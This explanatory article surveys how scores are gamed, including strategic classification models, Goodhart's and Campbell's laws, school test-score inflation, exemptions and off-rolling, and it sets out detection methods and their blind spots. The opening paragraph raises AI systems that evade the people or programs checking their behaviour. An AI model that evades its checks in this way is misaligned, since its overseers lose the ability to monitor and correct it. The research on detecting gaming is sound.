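# How people and institutions game scoring systems, from credit scores to school rankings

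## What counts as gaming a score, and how it is detected

A scoring system turns observations about a person or an institution into a number, grade or rank that somebody then acts on. Lenders use credit scores to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Education ministries judge schools by their pupils' test results, magazines rank universities, and search engines rank web pages. People and institutions that know a score will decide something they care about change what they do, and some of the changes raise the score without changing what it was supposed to measure. This is usually called gaming. Social scientists have documented it since at least the 1950s, and a newer question is how far their findings can guide expectations about AI systems that have reason to evade the people or programs checking their behaviour.

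Every score of this kind is meant to measure a quality that the scorer (whoever designs or runs the score) cannot see directly, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a child can read. The scorer instead uses proxies, which are observable things that tend to go with the quality, such as past repayments or answers to forty test questions. A formula combines the proxies into a result. The stakes are what the measured party, the person or institution being scored, gains or loses when the result changes. A proxy that works well in years of old records can fail once stakes are attached to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which is closely correlated with success at school. In theory an admissions office should want to know this number, but books are cheap, and parents who learn that it matters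 can buy more.

### Improvement, gaming and falsification

Gaming is raising a score without a matching improvement in the quality it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Improvement raises the quality itself, and the score with it, as when a student studies for an exam and earns a higher mark by knowing more. The parents with the attic of unread books are gaming, though they have told no lies and broken no rule. Falsification is gaming by reporting or recording something untrue, as when a loan applicant overstates their savings. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" more narrowly, for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. The wider sense has the advantage of covering both unread books and invented savings, which lead a scorer to overestimate quality in the same way.

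Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the distinction into a formula. Write Y for the quality and f for the scoring rule. Let everyone respond to the rule, and compare average quality afterwards with average quality before:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Which one it encourages depends on what causes what, and the scorer often does not know this. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired become better engineers. If contributing does not build skill and skilled people just tend to do more of it, the extra contributions are gaming. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal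 Strategic Linear Regression*, raise the same doubt about insurers that charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. The course may make people safer, or careful people may be more likely to take it.

A scorer cannot prevent gaming just by dropping every proxy that is only a symptom of quality. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but rewarding it produces knowledge if studying is the easiest way to raise it. The easiest way depends partly on how much the scorer checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a lender who looks at income, a credential and self-reported assets. If the loan is worth 1 to the applicant, earning the credential costs 0.6. Faking the asset figure costs 0.2, plus 2 times the chance of detection, because an applicant who is caught loses the loan and pays a penalty equal to its value. When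 the chance of detection is 5%, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. Raising the chance to 40% increases that cost to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead, even though the scoring formula is the same.

The dispute over what counts as gaming is moral as well as causal. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" usually means behavior that is bad from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and they cite scholars who hold that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to judge them. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) observe that creditworthy people routinely do artificial things to raise their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain time. This is gaming, because their ability to repay has not changed, but the lender may end up making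 a loan it would have wanted to make anyway. A count of gaming is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions are wrong, and a worse one to how many people are dishonest.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Discussions of gaming scores often cite two sayings from the 1970s, usually in somebody else's wording. The first, Goodhart's law, is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart presented it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in the paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the law's first appearance. Goodhart (1984) reprinted the paper as a chapter of *Monetary Theory and Practice*.

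The regularities in question were between measures of the money supply and national income. Central banks had targeted whichever measure had moved most steadily with income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, seemingly worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart recalls the remark in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Her claim is stronger, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

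The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed Campbell's law in the same decade, while writing about how to evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." Goodhart's law does not include this second effect, damage to the activity itself. Campbell's examples included police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that one researcher believed the burglar had never committed. These deals made the statistic inaccurate and the sentences unjust.

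*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a proxy loses its value. Suppose old records show that students whose parents drive an expensive car to the university's visit day tend to do well. If admissions officers start favoring applicants whose parents arrive in one, families will rent such a car for the day, and it will soon be a much weaker predictor of how students do.

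Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, asked when this must happen. In their model, a lender fits a formula to borrowers who had no reason to manipulate their figures, then announces it to new borrowers who do. When the lender refits the formula, the baseline, the weight on the proxy or both fall, unless the proxy predicted nothing to begin with. In this model, uneven manipulation is what reduces the proxy's predictive value. If every borrower adds the same fixed amount to their figure, the lender can subtract that amount and predict as well as before.

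### Who moves, and where they stop

The basic model of gaming a score, from Hardt and colleagues, is a game with two moves. First, the scorer publishes a rule. Then a party with features x (the facts the rule takes into account) can change them to x' at a cost c(x, x'). The party makes a change only if the gain from the new decision exceeds the cost, and it picks the lowest-cost x' that wins the better decision.

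A hypothetical lender approves everyone with a score of 620 or more. Approval is worth $400 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $15.

| Starting score | Cost of reaching 620 | Gain after cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 619 | $15 | $385 | moves |
| 600 | $300 | $100 | moves |
| 594 | $390 | $10 | moves |
| 593 | $405 | −$5 | stays |

Everyone up to 26 points below the cutoff (the score at which treatment changes abruptly) raises their score to 620, and nobody further down does. Nobody aims for 621, because the extra point costs $15 and brings no benefit. If 100 people were at every score before anyone reacted, the scores from 594 to 619 would empty out, and 2,600 people would join the 100 already at 620. An excess of cases just above a cutoff and a shortage just below it is called bunching.

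Real distributions are messier. Milli and colleagues think it unlikely that people play the best response. If only half of those in the band react, 50 people remain at each score from 594 to 619 and the pile at 620 shrinks to 1,400. People also misread the formula. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. In the paper's theory, such errors cause some people to stop short of the cutoff and some to overshoot it, while others give up when they could have made it or spend effort they did not need. A lender would see a hump above 620 and a dip below it, with blurred edges.

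Hardt and colleagues' model also treats any change in a party's features as gaming by assumption, because it measures the scorer's accuracy against the original features. The graph would look the same if all 2,600 people had earned their points by paying off debts and had become safer borrowers in the process.

### Four ways to detect gaming

Economists call the work of uncovering hidden behaviour forensic economics. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys the field, covering cases from teachers cheating on exams to road builders skimping on materials, and identifies common approaches and limitations. Four approaches matter most for detecting gamed scores.

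One way to detect gaming is to compare the score with an audit measure, a second measure of the same quality that people have little reason to game because it carries no stakes. Suppose a school's reading scores rise by 20 points on a high-stakes test, while the same pupils gain only 5 points on an audit test marked on the same scale. The other 15 points are score inflation, the part of a gain that does not appear on the audit measure. Some of that gap may have causes other than gaming, since the two tests may cover different skills and pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. The comparison also misses any trick that works on both tests, and it does not show who did what. It is useful only while little depends on the audit measure. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census over the vote count, despite the much heavier safeguards around voting. He thought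 they were right, because jobs and money had always depended on votes and until recently very little had depended on the census.

An analyst can detect bunching without a second measure, given a cutoff and a reasonable idea of what the distribution would look like without one. In New York, for example, high-school exam marks piled up strikingly at the pass mark. But an analyst cannot tell from bunching alone whether people gamed the score or made an honest effort to reach the cutoff, or which individuals moved. In the example, 100 of the 2,700 people at 620 never moved. Bunching also doesn't help where treatment changes gradually with the score. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, the interest rate falls smoothly as the score improves, and the borrowers with the weakest figures have the most to gain from manipulation, so they have no particular score at which to pile up.

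A scorer can also remove an opportunity for gaming and measure what changes. If a lender starts asking for bank statements and average claimed savings fall by a fifth the next month, the fall is a rough estimate of the earlier exaggeration. It is rough because the economy may have worsened in the same month, and some honest applicants may have savings but no paperwork. The larger worry is substitution, where applicants switch to exaggerating something else. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, suppose the lender raises the chance of detection to 40% for asset figures and leaves it at 5% for income. The applicant then gives up 0.4 by inflating income, which is still less than the 0.6 for the credential, and so lies about income instead. The asset figures become accurate, but the applicant still clears the bar, for 0.4 instead of the earlier 0.3, and a lender who watched only the final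 scores would conclude that nobody had been lying.

The most direct way to detect gaming is to compare reported figures with the underlying records, such as stated income with payslips or reported marks with answer sheets. This can establish that particular figures were falsified and whose they are, which the statistical methods rarely do. It is nearly useless against gaming within the rules, because the reported figures are true, as an inspector who counted the books in the attic would find. It also depends on somebody having kept an honest record. If police never write down a complaint, another of Campbell's examples, there is nothing to check their figures against. Checking also costs money and sometimes flags honest people, which is why, in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, more of it eventually does more harm than good.

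Even a careful analysis may not show exactly how much gaming takes place. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) studied upcoding in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, where organisations can get higher payments by recording patients as sicker than they are. The study's method can rank organisations by how prone they are to gaming, but the data can only narrow down how much each one does. The ranking also assumes that gaming explains all the differences between organisations, when some may provide better care. Because accusations of gaming can be used as a weapon, and some of the accused are less able than others to answer them, the study recommends running such a ranking alongside existing audits for a while before anyone acts on it.

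## Teaching the predictable part of a test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of American pupils, gives researchers an unusually good check on state test scores. It has produced results for individual states since 1990. No school, teacher or pupil gains or loses anything directly from it, and trained administrators give it instead of the pupils' own teachers. States run their own tests in the same subjects, and many attach rewards and penalties to the results. Where state scores rise much faster than NAEP scores, the usual explanation is that teachers have concentrated on what they expected the state test to cover.

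### Why a sample can mislead

A year of mathematics covers far more than anyone can test in an hour or two, so every test is a sample, like an opinion poll. A pollster can learn how millions of people will vote by asking a thousand of them, but not if a campaign has found out who those thousand are and visited them all first.

Ho and Polikoff explain in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2025) that school tests are predictable partly because test designers reuse the kinds of question that measure most efficiently and repeat some material to put different years' scores on one scale. Some content is also expensive to test. In 2011, Polikoff and colleagues compared 138 pairs of state tests and state standards (the official lists of what pupils should learn) and found that some parts of the standards went untested year after year.

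Teachers can shift time within a subject from content that rarely comes up on the test to content that usually does, which Ho and Polikoff call reallocation. Schools also do it between subjects, by cutting lessons in untested ones. Pupils do learn whatever gets the extra time, so it's hard to object to any particular lesson. But parents and officials read the score as a measure of the whole subject.

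Ho and Polikoff use "coaching" to mean teaching features of the test that are not part of the subject, such as how to eliminate obviously wrong options. Suppose a pupil taking a mathematics test knows the answers to 20 of 40 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Guessing the rest gives an expected score of 25. If the pupil learns to spot two implausible options in every question, the expected score rises to 30, even though the pupil knows no more mathematics.

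Reallocation can inflate a score even if every question on the test is good. Suppose a subject has ten equally important standards and a test worth 100 marks. In past papers, four of the standards usually supply 19 marks each, and the other six supply 4 each. The teacher has 100 hours, and each hour spent on a standard raises the share of its questions that the class can answer by 2 percentage points.

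| | Marks per standard | Hours per standard, before | Questions answered, before | Hours per standard, after | Questions answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four heavily tested standards | 19 | 10 | 60% | 17.5 | 75% |
| Six lightly tested standards | 4 | 10 | 60% | 5 | 50% |

The test score rises from 60 to 69. The class can still answer 60% of questions across the whole subject, because gains of 15 points on four standards cancel losses of 10 points on six others. An audit test with ten marks for each standard would show no change, so all 9 points are score inflation.

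In a real classroom, the tenth hour on a topic usually adds less than the first, so the same shift might leave the class knowing less overall. But the stakes may also push the school to find more teaching time. If it adds 10 hours and spreads them evenly, the score rises to 71 and knowledge of the subject to 62. The school can then report a gain of 11 points, although knowledge rose by only 2.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a general version of this problem in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. With one measured and one unmeasured task, write b for the bonus on a little more measured effort, and m₁ and m₂ for whatever else the worker gets from a little more effort on each. A worker with a fixed amount of effort to give will shift it around until

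m₁ + b = m₂

A larger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In the extreme case, a worker is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat salary and doesn't mind how to divide it between the tasks. Any bonus then moves all of the effort to the measured task. If the employer also needs the unmeasured task done, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the measurement. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who could neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if they were paid for test scores.

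The result depends on the tasks competing with each other. If practice with fractions makes algebra easier to teach, rewarding fractions may help both. Whether gains on the tested part of a subject spread to the rest is therefore an empirical question, which a group of researchers began to study in the late 1980s.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, high-poverty urban district that they had promised not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until the spring of 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, after four years of Test B, the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

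They reported results in grade equivalents, on which 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at that time of year and 0.1 is one school month. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on Test B in 1987. Part of that drop came from Test B's more recent and tougher national norms. The published score then climbed, especially between the first and second years, and had fully recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But when pupils took Test C that year, the median school scored only 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. With both tests on similar norms, the gap between them in 1990 was about six months. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on the test they had prepared for, and one scored more than three years lower.

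The reading results are more mixed. The median score fell by eight months when the district switched tests, and had regained only one month by 1990. Pupils did about as well on Test C as on Test B that year, which makes sense, since there had been hardly any gain on Test B to inflate. Even so, the median school scored about four months lower on Test C than it had in 1986.

To check whether pupils had made less effort on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style. The scores came within one month of the official ones, so neither low effort nor drilling on the exact questions in the official test can explain much of the gap. However, these pupils had sat the official test a few weeks earlier, and the practice could have hidden a small drop in effort.

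Another 707 pupils took a mathematics test that covered the same content as Test B in less familiar formats, including open-ended questions. Even after the researchers adjusted for its greater difficulty by trying it in two other districts, the pupils scored seven months lower on it than on Test B. Since the content matched, familiarity with the format was probably a large part of the problem in mathematics.

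### State tests and the national assessment

Evidence from one anonymous district offers limited support for a general claim. State-level comparisons are much broader but provide less information about what happened in classrooms.

Kentucky introduced its state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, in the early 1990s. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the large gains on it were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on the national NAEP test, according to Education Week (2008), which quotes Koretz calling the state gains "bogus". Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed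 the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

Kentucky's longer record is less damning. The state's average NAEP reading score rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, nearly three times the standard error, according to figures from Lauress Wise. Some of the rise may come from a change in who took the test, since the share of pupils left out rose from 3.9% to 8.9%.

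Test scores in Texas rose so fast in the 1990s, especially for black and Hispanic pupils, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared four-year gains on the state test with those on the national NAEP test, dividing each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores to put them on one scale. The state gains were several times larger, and Texas clearly outpaced the country on NAEP only in fourth-grade mathematics. By 1998 the gap between white and black pupils was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly.

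In a smaller study by Klein and colleagues, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the state tests in 1997 and, within weeks, two science tests and an open-ended mathematics test. Schools that did well on one of these extra tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlation between schools' average scores on the state mathematics test and the open-ended one was 0.02. Among individual pupils it was 0.46, which looks normal. We would expect roughly this pattern if schools differed greatly in how hard they prepared for the state test. Klein and colleagues seem right to have been reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that they had not chosen to be representative.

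Ho and Polikoff collect several later comparisons. The table lists them alongside those from Kentucky and Texas, with gains in standard deviations where the sources give them.

| Test | Period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | 1992–94 | sharp rise | slight fall |
| Texas, grade 4 reading | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| 26 states | 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
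| New York, grade 8 mathematics | 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 |
| Four states, mathematics | 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Four states, reading | 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year |

The periods depend on when NAEP tested each subject, so they are only rough upper limits on how long inflation took to appear. In Kentucky, inflation appeared within two years. In the unnamed district, most of the recovery on the new test came between its first and second years. The Texas and New York gains built up within four years.

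Differences in pupils' effort or in what the two tests cover can explain these gaps only if something changed over the period. If pupils always make less effort on NAEP, their scores will be lower every year, but the trend will be the same. Ho and Polikoff point out that such changes are possible, for example if weaker pupils start skipping the state test. Differing content is also a limited explanation, since reading in Texas can't differ much from reading elsewhere.

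The four-state figures in the table come from Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007). They show real progress as well as inflation, since more than half of the mathematics gain and a third of the reading gain also appear on NAEP. Jacob examined individual questions from the Texas state test and NAEP to see why the trends diverged. Obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the divergence. Differences in the skills and formats tested accounted for the state test's faster gains among fourth-graders, as teaching to the test would predict, but not among eighth-graders, for whom the cause remains unclear.

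Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak looked for the same behaviour in a 2014 study of tests in three states. A small number of standards typically supplied a large share of the marks, while the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in earlier years. Teachers may have spent more time on those standards because they expected them to be tested again, or because those standards were the most important, so the evidence is consistent with reallocation but doesn't establish it.

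### Do high stakes cause the inflation?

Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, accepts that scores inflate, but he blames lax test security rather than high stakes. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, published in Nonpartisan Education Review, even calls score inflation common. Phelps argues that if teachers can see the questions in advance, or give the same form of a test year after year, scores will drift upwards whether or not anything depends on them. His article *Source of Lake Wobegon* is named after the "Lake Wobegon effect", the late-1980s finding that almost every state reported being above the national average. In it he calls the evidence against high stakes thin and complains that the 1991 study doesn't identify its district or tests.

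The complaint about anonymity is fair, because nobody outside the research team can recheck the result. But there was a reason for the anonymity, since one of the study's main sites pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

The 1991 study contains some evidence against Phelps's view of the cause. If teachers had leaked or drilled the official questions, pupils should have done noticeably worse on the parallel form, which had new ones, but they did not. Loose security in a broader sense could still have played a part, since teachers had four years with the same commercial test, which was plenty of time to learn its style.

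Texas is harder to judge. The state wrote new questions every year and published the old ones, so teachers could not just reuse last year's answers. But the new questions closely resembled the old, and teachers gave the test to their own pupils, which made cheating possible. Jacob's fourth-grade result favours predictability over leaks as the explanation. Phelps's account is one of several that could still explain the eighth-grade gap.

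None of these studies varied the stakes while holding security constant, or the reverse, so they can't separate the two causes. The two may well work together. Stakes give teachers a reason to raise scores by whatever means are available, and Koretz himself told Education Week (2008) that inflating scores requires knowing something about the coming test. Tighter security would stop teachers from teaching leaked questions, but they could still study past papers and notice that the same topics come up every spring.

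### Real gains under accountability

Pressure raises NAEP scores, at least in mathematics, which it would not do if it produced only test preparation. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob studied the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law passed in 2001 that required every state to test pupils and act on the results. Some states already had such systems, so if the law had any effect, NAEP scores should have changed more in the states that did not. In their 2011 study, Dee and Jacob found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics. In 2002, before the law took full effect, Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb had made a similar comparison of states with different accountability systems. Ho and Polikoff group that study with others that found positive effects of about the same size. The evidence for reading is much weaker.

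Texas again provides some of the most interesting evidence, because it covers adult life rather than another test. Ho and Polikoff describe high schools there that were at risk of a "Low Performing" label in the 1990s. Their pupils' scores on the state test rose, more of the pupils went on to finish college, and they earned more at age 25. Coaching in test technique alone would not have raised their later earnings, so some of the learning must have been real. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, apparently because some schools moved weak pupils into categories exempt from the test.

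Experts disagree about how large these effects are. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that effects on low-stakes tests tended to be small, and effectively zero for a number of programmes. Ho and Polikoff are more positive. They give more weight to recent studies with better methods, and argue that a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is not small, particularly if it accumulates over several years of school. Their case looks strongest for mathematics in the early grades.

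Both findings can be true of the same school, as in the hypothetical class whose reported gain was 11 points and whose real gain was 2. Accountability seems to have led some schools to teach more mathematics, but it also led them to report more progress than they had made. So a scorer who finds evidence of either inflation or real learning shouldn't rule out the other.

### Putting audit questions inside the test

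*Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that aligning a test more closely with the standards is not enough to ensure that teaching to the test means teaching the right things. A well-aligned test is still a sample, so teachers can still drop the important material it leaves out. Kentucky's test was part of a standards-based programme, and Koretz counts its score inflation among the most serious on record. He recommends going further, with redesigned tests, attainable targets, several measures instead of one and more room for professional judgement.

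Separate audit tests have drawbacks. NAEP does not test every subject or grade each year, and it has no results for individual schools. A special audit can fill the gap, as in the 1991 study, but pupils may not take it seriously. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed hiding audit questions among the ordinary ones in the test that counts, so that pupils would have the same reason to try hard on both.

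Ho and Polikoff describe two kinds of audit question. A content audit question covers part of the subject that the ordinary questions tend to neglect, which helps detect reallocation. A style audit question covers familiar content in an unfamiliar form, to detect coaching. In the ten-standard example, a few extra questions on the six neglected standards would have shown the fall from 60% to 50% while the official score was rising. An analyst could then look for schools where pupils did well on the ordinary questions but unexpectedly badly on the audit ones. The analyst would need some idea of how hard the audit questions are for pupils whose teachers have not prepared them for the test, since a gap might only mean that the new questions were harder.

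Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) ran the first three trials, using mathematics tests in three grades where other research had already documented inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports that the audit questions often worked as expected, despite strong biases that made inflation harder to detect. Adding such questions is difficult in practice. Tests have little spare room, and some content goes untested because good questions about it are expensive to write. The audit questions would also have to keep changing, or teachers would start preparing for them too.

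The economist Derek Neal has proposed using two separate tests. One would track progress, staying much the same from year to year and having no direct stakes for teachers or schools. The other would carry the stakes, and its content and format would change so much each year that the only useful preparation would be learning the subject. Its scores would not be comparable from one year to the next, but officials would use them only to compare schools whose pupils had similar scores the year before.

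## Choosing which pupils and which courses count

Teaching to a predictable test at least changes what pupils know, but a school can also raise its average just by changing whose results count. Suppose five pupils would score 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, an average of 60. If the weakest pupil misses the test, the average rises to 65. If that pupil has moved to a neighbouring school where three pupils score 35, 30 and 25, that school's average also rises, from 30 to 32.5, even though nobody at either school has learned anything.

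An audit test won't reveal selective testing if the same pupils miss both tests. Researchers have to look at who is missing, so most of the evidence comes from enrolment, disability and discipline records.

### Exempting weak pupils

Florida introduced a statewide test in the 1996–97 school year and used it to identify low-performing schools. Pupils with speech or language impairments had to take it, but the results of pupils in most other disability categories, including learning disabilities, did not count towards the school's record. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), the economists Figlio and Getzler followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties between 1991 and 1999 to see whether schools began placing more pupils in the categories that did not count.

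Schools did put more pupils in the exempt categories, although it's hard to say how much of the increase the test caused. The share of pupils in those categories rose from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% in the year before the test, and then to 10.8% by 1998–99. The rise therefore began before the test, though schools may have been preparing for it. Figlio and Getzler compared the same pupils before and after the test was introduced, and estimated that it raised the chance of an exempt classification by 5.6 percentage points. That estimate ignores the existing trend and is larger than the whole rise over the seven years, so it is almost certainly too high. With a trend included, the estimate for better-off pupils fell to 1 point. The increase for pupils poor enough to qualify for free lunches was still 3.9 points larger than that, or 1.6 points larger in a stricter comparison covering two of the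 counties.

The grade in which schools reclassified pupils is better evidence. Fourth grade was the first year in which the test had consequences for schools. Among low-income third-graders not yet classified as disabled, the share in an exempt category a year later rose from 3.3% to 3.8% after the test was introduced. There was no significant change for better-off pupils or in the other elementary grades. A general increase in diagnoses of learning disabilities would have affected other grades too. But the effect is small, about one extra pupil in 200.

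Reclassification may have greatly affected those pupils, since it can change their classes and how they are taught, and some may have benefited. It was also expensive, because American schools spent nearly twice as much on the average special-education pupil as on other pupils.

Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, could make more precise predictions about Texas because the state's school ratings had cutoffs. From 1993 Texas rated each school as low-performing, acceptable, recognized or exemplary, mainly on the share of its pupils who passed state tests. About a quarter of pupils did not count toward the ratings, because they were in special education, had limited English, were absent on test day or had recently joined the district. Until 1997 a pupil listed as Juan Garcia in the autumn and John Garcia in the spring would have been treated as a newcomer and excluded.

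Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils in the tested grades, of whom 750 count and 510 pass. Its pass rate is 68%, and it needs 70% for the next rating. If it exempts another 22 pupils who would have failed, its rate becomes 510 out of 728, just over 70%. The same 22 exemptions would not change the rating of a school at 55%. If schools were gaming the ratings, exemptions should have risen most at schools where they could change the rating.

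Cullen and Reback found this pattern, particularly within schools. Texas required white, Hispanic, black and economically disadvantaged pupils to reach the pass rate separately, so one group could hold down a whole school's rating. In years when Hispanic or black pupils were that group, their exemption rates rose relative to other pupils at the same school, by 2.3 percentage points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for black pupils. The rates for white pupils did not rise in this way. The separate targets were meant to stop schools from neglecting any group, but they also gave schools a reason to exempt pupils in whichever group was behind.

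The effect on whole schools was weaker. A large increase in the benefit of extra exemptions made a school about 11% more likely to raise its exemption rate that year. Cullen and Reback call the gaming "moderate", which seems right. The overall exemption rate fell after 1995 while pass rates kept climbing, so exemptions cannot explain much of the "Texas miracle". Cullen and Reback also cite Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond's comparison of states, which found no link between strong accountability and special-education rates after allowing for trends. Gaming by schools near a cutoff could easily be too small to show up in state totals.

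In 1999, Texas began counting the scores of special-education pupils and of pupils who took the test in Spanish. The No Child Left Behind Act later required schools to test at least 95% of pupils and set a separate target for those with disabilities. Figlio and Getzler predicted that this would give schools a reason to classify strong pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled, to raise the disabled group's pass rate.

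### Suspensions at test time

A simpler way for a school to keep a pupil out of a test is to suspend them that week. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes a study in which Figlio examined 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years. Each incident led to the suspension of two pupils, so Figlio could compare their punishments. Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for 2.35 days on average, compared with 1.91 for higher-achieving pupils. Prejudice or worse disciplinary records could explain that difference, but the gap widened substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades whose results counted.

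Jay Greene, an education researcher who had also studied the Florida test, told Education Week that the finding was valid but the effects were fairly minimal. A spokeswoman for the state education department said the tactic would no longer work because Florida had based rewards on improvement since 2002. But unless the state compares each pupil with their own earlier results, a school can still show improvement by keeping more weak pupils at home this year than last.

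Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that Virginia schools under threat of sanctions changed their menus during testing periods, serving more of the nutrients that improve thinking in the short term.

### Helping pupils near the pass mark

Schools can also test every pupil but choose which ones to help. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and an hour of extra tuition adds one mark. Four pupils are on 45, 46, 47 and 48. Fourteen hours of tuition will get all four of them to 50. If the teacher gives those hours to a pupil on 20 or a pupil on 80 instead, the total number of marks gained is the same, but the pass rate doesn't change, because the first pupil reaches only 34 and the second would already have passed.

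Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found Chicago results consistent with this. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range after the district introduced its own accountability reforms in 1996, and again after No Child Left Behind took effect in 2002. The least advanced pupils did not gain in either case.

Calling all of this gaming would be harsh, since the pupils in the middle may well have learned more. But the pass rate still misleads parents who take it as a sign that the whole school is improving. An average score would be less misleading, because a pupil who goes from 20 to 21 raises it as much as one who goes from 48 to 49.

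### Removing pupils from the roll

Pupils in England take GCSEs, their main school exams, at the end of Year 11, when they are about 16. The government's league tables broadly count the pupils on a school's roll in January of that year, so a school has a reason to remove pupils before then if they are likely to do badly. Off-rolling means informally pushing pupils out for the school's benefit, for instance by encouraging their parents to educate them at home. Removing pupils because of their academic results is against the law, as the Department for Education told FE News in *Thousands of pupils in England routinely removed from schools*.

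The research group FFT Education Datalab traced the pupils who finished secondary school in 2015. Nearly 20,000 had left a mainstream school and never appeared at another state-funded one. Fewer than 6% of them got five good GCSEs including English and mathematics, compared with about 57% of pupils in mainstream schools.

Datalab recalculated the tables to see how much pupils' departures had raised schools' results. It divided each pupil's results among schools according to time spent there, so a pupil who left after four of the five years would still count as four-fifths of a pupil. Pass rates fell by 1.6 percentage points on average. They fell by at least 5 points in 125 schools, including one where the rate dropped from 61% to 44%. England has roughly 3,400 secondaries, according to the London Review of Books' *When pupils get managed out*.

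These figures measure how much schools benefited from departures, not how many they caused. Pupils also leave because their families move house, emigrate or choose private schools, and schools don't have to record the reason, according to Tes' *One in 12 secondary pupils?*. In *Who's left?*, a summary of Datalab's work, Nye doubts that the data alone can give a precise figure for off-rolling.

The existing estimates measure different things. Of the pupils who reached the end of Year 11 in 2018, 24,600 had left state education, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Who's Left 2019, part two* (2019). After allowing for emigration and deaths, Datalab estimated that between 6,700 and 9,200 were still in England but either took no qualifications or did not count in any school's results. The Education Policy Institute, a think tank, counted 55,300 unexplained exits after trying to exclude moves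 that families had chosen, according to The Independent's *Nearly 50,000 children disappear from schools without explanation, study finds*. Just 6% of secondary schools accounted for 23% of these exits.

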